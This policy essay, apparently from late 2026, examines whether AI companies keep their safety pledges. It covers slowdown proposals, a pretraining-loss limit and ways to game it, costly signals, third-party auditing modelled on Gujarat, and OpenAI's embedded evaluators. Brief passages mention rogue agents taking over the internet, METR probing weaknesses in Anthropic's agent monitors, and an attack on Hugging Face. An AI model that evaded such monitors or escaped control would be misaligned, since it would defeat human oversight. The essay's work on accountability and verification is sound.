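The AI harms that worry people most haven't happened, so nobody can count them. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because American factories must report their toxic emissions, and engineers in Bangladesh could see whether a factory had fixed a staircase. The closest equivalent for AI is a count of how often models escape from test environments, but a company could reduce that count to zero and still be about to lose control of a stronger model.

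Tests are a partial substitute, and they are becoming less effective. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. If a company can't tell how capable its model is, it is hard to show whether the company has kept a promise about capability.

On balance, these differences seem to make AI companies more likely than older industries to act after visible accidents, and less likely to accept a lasting limit on growth.

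### The calls to slow down

The events of late 2026 are the hardest case for the argument, because the companies themselves asked for restraint. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he warned that rogue AI agents might take over the whole internet, possibly within six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed soon afterwards. Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work.

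The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei also said that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. This limit may be right, but like the clauses about careless rivals in the companies' frameworks, it lets whoever estimates the lead decide how much slowing the promise requires.

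The timing was politically convenient. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The accord came 17 days after the essay. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

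Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. In the second part of his essay, Amodei asked Congress for laws on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Coming from an industry insider, that is close to endorsing premise 1.

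The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which is less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require of every company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, so the September agreement may not have held once the details were known.

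Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That overstates the problem, because a limit that moves only after someone has proved the safeguards work would be a real one. But the two principles leave open where the limit is and who decides whether the proof is good enough.

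### A limit that companies could measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a number to attach such limits to. When a language model reads a text it hasn't seen before, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where N is the number of pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. Companies would promise not to train a model below an agreed L until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

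Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity across these models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text was small.

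If the acceleration is real, a limit can quickly go out of date. Suppose companies set one at 0.05 below today's best model. They would reach it in about four months at the new rate, compared with about 27 at the old one. Companies that expected two years of unrestricted growth would reach the limit before they had agreed on an auditor.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but said that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A company held to a limit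 on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Boltanski and Chiapello would have called this a displacement, since the company would be passing a test that no longer measured what people cared about.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company might cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss, L, would be infinite, and the model would appear to be as far from the limit as possible. An auditor would spot this trick at once but would probably miss some subtler ones.

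They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit moved or somebody broke it. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. They think the limit would gain some time and could improve with practice.

### How a sincere company could still race

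Sacks responded to the September call by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage) or an election stunt. But a sincere company might also fail this test, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose two companies would each count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if only one slows down, and 3% if both slow down. A company that slows down alone loses 40 points of business, and its rival gains 30. If both slow down, each loses 15.

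| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Company races** | −100 | −50 |
| **Company slows down** | −120 | −45 |

The company does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or slows down. It can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. With these numbers, it should slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. That confidence is hard to reach without a way to check, which helps explain why so many of the proposals are about evaluators and measurements.

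If each company gained 40 points from racing ahead instead of 30, racing would always be its better choice. The agreement would then fail without a penalty for breaking it, however much checking there was. Which version is closer to the real situation depends on how afraid the executives are compared with how much they want to win. Outsiders can't observe the fear or the desire to win, and a call for everyone to slow down would look the same in both versions.

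### Three ways to read the calls

The most hopeful reading is that the critics won. The companies now repeat warnings that critics made years ago, and some of their actions since then have put them at a disadvantage, such as publishing figures that help competitors. This reading predicts that at least one company will accept a limit tight enough to stop a model it was already planning, let someone else decide when the limit changes, and keep to it after the public loses interest. It also predicts changes in Anthropic's published measurements, such as how much computing power goes to each kind of work, which the company says it would expect to shift if companies coordinated on pace.

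Another possibility is that the companies absorbed the demand for a pause by turning it into managed pacing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* provides the best evidence, calling human control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits". This is a very clear example of what Boltanski and Chiapello describe, in which a criticism becomes part of the case for the thing criticised. If this reading is right, companies will publish plenty of measurements and limits but change each limit before it stops anyone, and they will oppose any law that imposes a pause.

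Sacks accuses established companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they ask for rules because they can afford to obey them and newcomers can't. If he is right, they should lose interest in a bill that exempts small developers and push hardest for duties that fall on new companies and on makers of open models, which neither of the other readings predicts.

The evidence so far is against the simple form of the capture reading, in which companies support regulation to protect themselves from rivals. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which applies in full only to large developers. A cap on the strongest models would also let weaker companies catch up, which a market leader would not usually want. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October looks more like pre-emption, which fits recuperation better than capture.

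Each of the three readings can be true of someone. The economist Bruce Yandle described how American Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Researchers and executives inside one AI company might support the same proposal for reasons just as different. Recuperation currently explains the most, since the companies have adopted nearly everything about a slowdown except a fixed limit. But the proposals are less than three months old, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the companies will soon have to take positions on actual bills.

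### Six predictions

Researchers developed the argument from older industries without looking at AI, so the AI record so far is a fair first test of it. That record mostly supports the argument, although Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits counts against it. The test is imperfect because anyone choosing the premises in 2026 already knows how most of these cases turned out. Only events from December 2026 onward can confirm predictions suggested by the AI record itself.

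If AI companies follow the pattern of older industries, they will probably hire auditors and keep the bad news private, as clothing brands did. They are also likely to avoid any shared limit that stops them growing, just as French employers kept the concessions that paid for themselves. And they are likely to drop some goals with deadlines without comment, as happened with many emissions targets.

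The AI record suggests that companies first loosen clauses that require them to halt and clauses that contain a fixed number. Google DeepMind loosened its threshold for AI research, and four companies loosened their pledges to pause. Pauses have been short and have followed embarrassing incidents. No company has withheld a finished model for long after a rival released a better one.

| Suggested by | Prediction | What would refute it | Rough odds |
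|---|---|---|---:|
| Factory audits | By 29 September 2027, no more than one of the accord's six signatories publishes an outside auditor's report that names a control that failed | Two or more do | 80% |
| French employers after 1968 | By 30 November 2027, no leading developer stops a training run because it has reached a numerical limit it shares with a rival | One does | 85% |
| Emissions targets | Of the safety goals that companies had published by December 2026 with a deadline in 2027, at least a fifth have no reported outcome by 31 March 2028 | Companies report the outcome of more than four-fifths | 65% |
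| AI frameworks | In revisions published by 31 December 2027, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together loosen more halting conditions and fixed numbers than they tighten | They tighten at least as many | 75% |
| AI releases | Through 2027, any company holding back a finished model on safety grounds releases it within 60 days of a rival releasing a stronger one than its best public model | A company holds out longer | 65% |
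| OpenAI's pauses | Through 2027, every pause in frontier training follows a publicly known incident and lasts less than 60 days | A pause lasts longer, or a test result alone causes one | 80% |

The odds are judgements, but they let readers score the argument as a whole. Four or five of the six predictions should come true. If three or fewer do, the comparison with older industries deserves much less trust, and so do the patterns drawn from AI's short record. The emissions comparison needs at least ten dated goals to mean much, and the prediction about rivals can be tested only when a company is holding a model back. Anthropic's decision in November could provide the first such case.

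Of all the results in the table, a company stopping for six months while its rivals carried on would weaken the argument most, because that is unlikely if premise 1 is true. A new law could spoil the test. If Congress gave a regulator the power to block training runs or releases in 2027, premise 2 would no longer be true in the United States, and companies that then kept their promises might just be obeying the law.

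## How outsiders can tell practice from rhetoric

Nobody can score most of those predictions before late 2027, but customers, legislators and job applicants have to decide now which companies to believe. A company's account of its own intentions is little help, because a careless company has every reason to give the same account as a careful one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, starts from this problem. The usual answer is to look for a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a company's intentions because an insincere company would have to give up too much to do it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants, who may take a hard degree partly to show employers how able they are.

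### When a promise separates careful companies from careless ones

Suppose a promise to let outsiders test every model before release would be worth $50 million to a company in extra sales and easier recruitment. Keeping the promise would cost a careful company $20 million, because the testers would find little to fix. It would cost a careless company $90 million, mostly in delays. The careful company would gain $30 million by promising and the careless one would lose $40 million, so only the careful one promises, and outsiders can tell them apart.

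In general, the signal works only if

careful company's cost < benefit of promising < careless company's cost

Both companies would promise if the benefit rose to $100 million, and neither would if it fell to $10 million, so outsiders would learn nothing in either case. They also learn nothing from an act that costs both companies the same, however expensive it is. For example, the tobacco companies' full-page advertisements of 1954 would have cost an honest industry just as much.

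Now suppose that a company may rewrite its promise whenever it likes, at a price of $5 million in bad press and annoyed staff. The careless company can promise, collect most of the $50 million, and rewrite the promise when the testing becomes inconvenient. Its cost is the smaller of two amounts:

cost of promising = min(cost of keeping the promise, cost of rewriting it)

Rewriting the promise costs $5 million here, so the careless company also makes the promise and gains about $45 million. The promise would again distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if rewriting it cost more than $50 million, as it might if large customers had the promise in their contracts.

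A promise costs a careless company even less if it is conditional. If there is only a 10% chance that a model will ever reach the danger threshold, the expected cost of keeping the promise falls from $90 million to $9 million. The pause commitments of 2023 were both conditional and easy to rewrite, so outsiders could learn very little from them about which companies would keep their word.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) points out that the effect of a costly signal is almost always mixed up with the effects of other events, so researchers know little about how such signals work in practice.

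### Four ways of paying for a signal

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Georgetown think tank CSET, sorts costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost. It covers governments as well as companies.

A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a promise to test every model. It faces that embarrassment only if it backs down.

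Sunk costs are paid at the start, whatever happens later. A company that builds a large testing facility has spent the money even if it never sells another model, but it can still ignore the test results.

Instalment costs are those a company continues to bear over time. CSET's example is tools that account for how the chips in a data centre are used. An AI company that let an auditor track how its chips are used this way would face the inconvenience every month.

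Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can earn them back, depending on what it does next. For example, it might spend heavily on models whose reasoning people can inspect, then recover the money because engineers can find faults in such models more easily.

Most AI safety promises are meant to bind the company, but they work badly when the company can rewrite them. Instalment costs, which a company bears over time, look more useful because its intentions can change. A burden its managers still accept in 2026 is good evidence of what they want that year, while a large payment in 2023 is weak evidence.

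### Strong signals, weaker ones and ways to fake them

The grades below depend on how much harder a signal would be for a careless company to send than for a careful one, and on how easily the company could reverse it. These grades are judgements, and a signal's grade should fall if there is evidence that the company is faking it.

| Signal | Grade | How a company can fake it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
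| Delay or lost revenue that the company has actually borne | Strong | Describe an unfinished product or a shortage of computers as caution | Rivals' release dates, financial reports, share prospectuses |
| Power to halt work, held outside the product side | Strong once someone has used it | Give a veto to people whom the chief executive can dismiss | Board charters, and what happened to anyone who said no |
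| Independent testing with enough access and time | Strong if the tester controls the report | Narrow the scope, shorten the visit or choose a friendly tester | The tester's own account of its limits |
| Publication of unfavourable results | Fairly strong | Admit small faults and keep quiet about large ones | Whether the company or the press reported a failure first |
| Specific thresholds with consequences | Fair | Set the threshold too high to matter, or add "as appropriate" | Current and earlier versions of the framework |
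| Protected whistleblowers | Fair | Open a hotline but keep a gag clause in leavers' contracts | Exit agreements, lawsuits, former employees |
| Lobbying that matches public statements | Fair | Lobby through a trade association or an executive's private donations | Lobbying and election-spending records, drafts of bills |
| Itemised change records | Fair | List many small edits and omit the important one | A comparison of the two texts |

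Delay comes first because a company can't recover lost sales by editing a document. Companies tended to act on the emissions targets that investors disliked, which supports this ranking. But a delay can also be good publicity. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 language model in 2019, citing the danger of misuse, some critics suspected a stunt to make the model sound powerful (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders should therefore ask what the company lost as well as how long it waited.

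The Peach Bottom nuclear plant is the best evidence that someone outside a company should have the power to halt its operations, because the industry's inspectors could only criticise the plant, while the regulator could close it. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman shows that formal power may not be enough.

The case for longer and deeper testing comes mostly from 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were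 often unreliable. Many earlier evaluators saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Bad news that a company publishes about itself, such as the missed emissions targets, is informative because companies rarely publicise it. It gets a slightly lower grade than outside testing because the company still chooses which bad news to publish.

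A specific threshold at least gives critics something to quote, and one such threshold contributed to OpenAI's slowdown on Astra. Hedged wording is much less useful, because it lets a company skip a test without breaking its promise. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

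OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* shows why a good whistleblowing policy gets only a fair grade. It forbids retaliation, confirms that employees may report to government agencies, and describes an anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. That month, OpenAI was still pressing departing employees to promise not to criticise it, so someone who read only about the hotline would have overestimated how free staff were to speak.

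A company that privately lobbies against rules it praises in public is probably not sincere about them. But lobbying can be hard to interpret, because a company can honestly prefer a mild law to no law, and its executives may fund the other side, as OpenAI's president did.

A company's change records are good evidence of whether it is candid about its documents, but not about its conduct. Zhu checked a small revision of Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, in which five of 61 commitments changed materially. A marked-up copy showed all five, but a reader with only the company's written summaries would have missed or misunderstood two. Across companies, whether the account of changes was a list or an essay made little clear difference. The accounts that mentioned the most separate changes obscured the least.

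Four other things often impress people but are weak signals: a long safety framework, a large number of safety papers, a big safety staff, and leaders who say they are worried. A careless company can have all of them. A long framework is easy to write, and safety papers can bring prestige and sometimes improve the product. Even a well-known safety team can lack computing power, as OpenAI's superalignment team did. Leaders can easily say they are worried, and doing so may even suggest to investors that the product is powerful. None of this counts against a company, but it doesn't help outsiders distinguish one company from another.

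### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting plants choose their auditors

The high grade for independent testing rests partly on an experiment in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

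The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
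4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these plants, without warning the plants' auditors, to find out how honestly they were reporting. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

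The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from hiring more honest auditors.

The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

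The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four rules mattered most, because they were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, so that rule probably helped. The rules also seem to depend on each other. A flat fee wouldn't stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor if it could still choose one, and random assignment wouldn't help much if nobody checked the readings. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can.

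### How independent are AI evaluators?

AI evaluators depend on AI companies for access even when they take no money from them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outsiders usually get access because a company has invited or hired them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who refuses payment to stay independent may still hesitate to write something that would end their access.

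Future jobs and personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

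Gyges is right about the lack of authority. The ties are a weaker objection, because few people can evaluate frontier models and most of them know each other. METR also disclosed the ties and has publicly reported weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. Still, a body that depends on one company's goodwill shouldn't be the only check on that company.

Some protections for auditors' independence would be easy to adopt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited. It also notes that many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

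Goodfire is one of four organisations that OpenAI has chosen to assess it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor whose client might buy it has a strong reason to please the client. But turning down $5 billion is strong evidence of independence, unless the owners expected a better price later.

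Under rules modeled on Gujarat's, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and a body they didn't control would assign the evaluators. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and evaluators whose results it confirmed would get more work. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate whoever pays from whoever evaluates.

New American laws don't go that far. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but the developer hires the auditor, which is how Gujarat's system worked before the experiment. A September 2026 California law lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers, but no company has to use one.

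The Gujarat design wouldn't transfer perfectly to AI. A second laboratory can check a chimney's pollution reading a few days later, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that way. A second team could repeat narrower tests, such as whether a monitoring system detects bad behaviour that testers have planted. Evaluators are also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and random assignment would achieve much less with four or five.

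The biggest difference between Gujarat and AI is the regulator. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. Owners of the dirtiest plants feared honest reports because the regulator could act on them. The same reforms in AI might produce honest reports that companies feel free to ignore.

### How to keep track of a promise

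Outsiders don't need anyone's permission to do the following, and one careful person could do it for a few companies.

1. **Save every version.** Keep the file, its date and its hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document without giving the new text a new label, and couldn't retrieve three older versions at all.
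2. **Compare the texts promise by promise.** Look for a "will" that has become a "may", a missing number, or a promise that has moved to another document. The Midas Project already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.
3. **List the promises with due dates.** Turn vague wording into questions with yes-or-no answers, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. If the company gave no date, set a date on which to look again.
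4. **Record trigger events.** A conditional promise matters when its condition is met, so note each release, serious incident and threshold that a company says it has reached or can't rule out.
5. **Keep "no evidence" apart from "breach".** A breach requires evidence that the company did something it had ruled out, or failed to do something by the time it was due. Silence is not enough.
6. **Ask the company.** In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named several of its outside testers and said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The answer may be incomplete, but the company is then on record.
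7. **Publish corrections.** AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, once listed Meta among the companies that hadn't published a whistleblowing policy. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had a Meta policy to assess. An old entry can be accurate when someone writes it and unfair a year later.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. This promise is worth tracking because it is recent, public and specific enough to check.

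The first document to save is Altman's post. The second is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its wording is narrower than the post's, offering assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz notes that the announcement presents the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

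On 22 September, OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, which included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

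Outsiders can then turn the phrase "employee-like access" into a set of questions. The answers in this table come from the assessors' announcements, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Question | Evidence by 4 December 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Do outside evaluators work inside OpenAI? | Apollo agreed to send six people for four months, and Transluce a team for six weeks | Yes, by agreement |
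| Can they examine unreleased models and training records? | Apollo gets a selection; METR's first study covers one large training run | Partly |
| Can they talk freely to staff? | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who approach it and aren't on an approved list | No |
| Can they read the company's internal messages? | No, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale | Probably not |
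| Can they publish unfavourable findings? | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Promised, not yet tested |

The last row is complicated because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but readers may never learn what the employee said.

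The tracker should not have a row on whether the access is permanent, because people should be held only to what they themselves promised. Amodei promised "ongoing" access at Anthropic, but Charnock and colleagues attribute that part only to him.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by telling NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Those are fair points about a new kind of work, but the assessors' present access still isn't like an employee's.

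The right entry for now is "partly met" rather than "breach", because neither NPR nor Mowshowitz mentions a deadline and the pilots have only just begun. If Apollo's team started when the company announced the pilot, its four months should end around the middle of March 2027, which is a sensible date to look again. If OpenAI hasn't widened access by then and has no plan to, "not kept" would be fair.

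The pilot is also a better signal than the pledge. Altman's post required nothing of OpenAI on the day he published it, whereas the assessors take up researchers' time every week and may find something embarrassing.

### Objections to keeping score

Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish conclusions. This is reasonable if the evaluators can tell the public what they were not allowed to see or publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition of working with OpenAI. A tracker could accept secrecy under that condition and mark a company down when nobody independent has seen the evidence. Wang and colleagues think companies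 could probably disclose somewhat more without hurting their finances, reputation or security.

Another objection is that safety policies have to change as companies learn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that the company will update it as its processes and legal duties change. A company shouldn't have to keep running a useless test, but it could agree that any looser rule will apply only to models it hasn't begun to train. It could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't escape an expensive promise by rewriting it at the last minute. In the earlier example, the careless company would have to bear the full $90 million for its current model, so outsiders could again use the promise to tell it apart from the careful company.

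The most serious objection to harsh scoring is that it may lead companies to promise less. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing predicts this, and California's law already gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks modest. Scorekeepers can reduce the problem by recording what a company does separately from what it promised. OpenAI would then get credit for giving four organisations access, even though that access falls short of Altman's pledge. A rival that had promised nothing and given nobody access would rank below it. Mowshowitz does much the same in prose when he welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but insists that it doesn't meet the commitment.

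Some companies will make fewer promises anyway. That is a loss if they also do less, but not if they only drop promises they were never going to keep.
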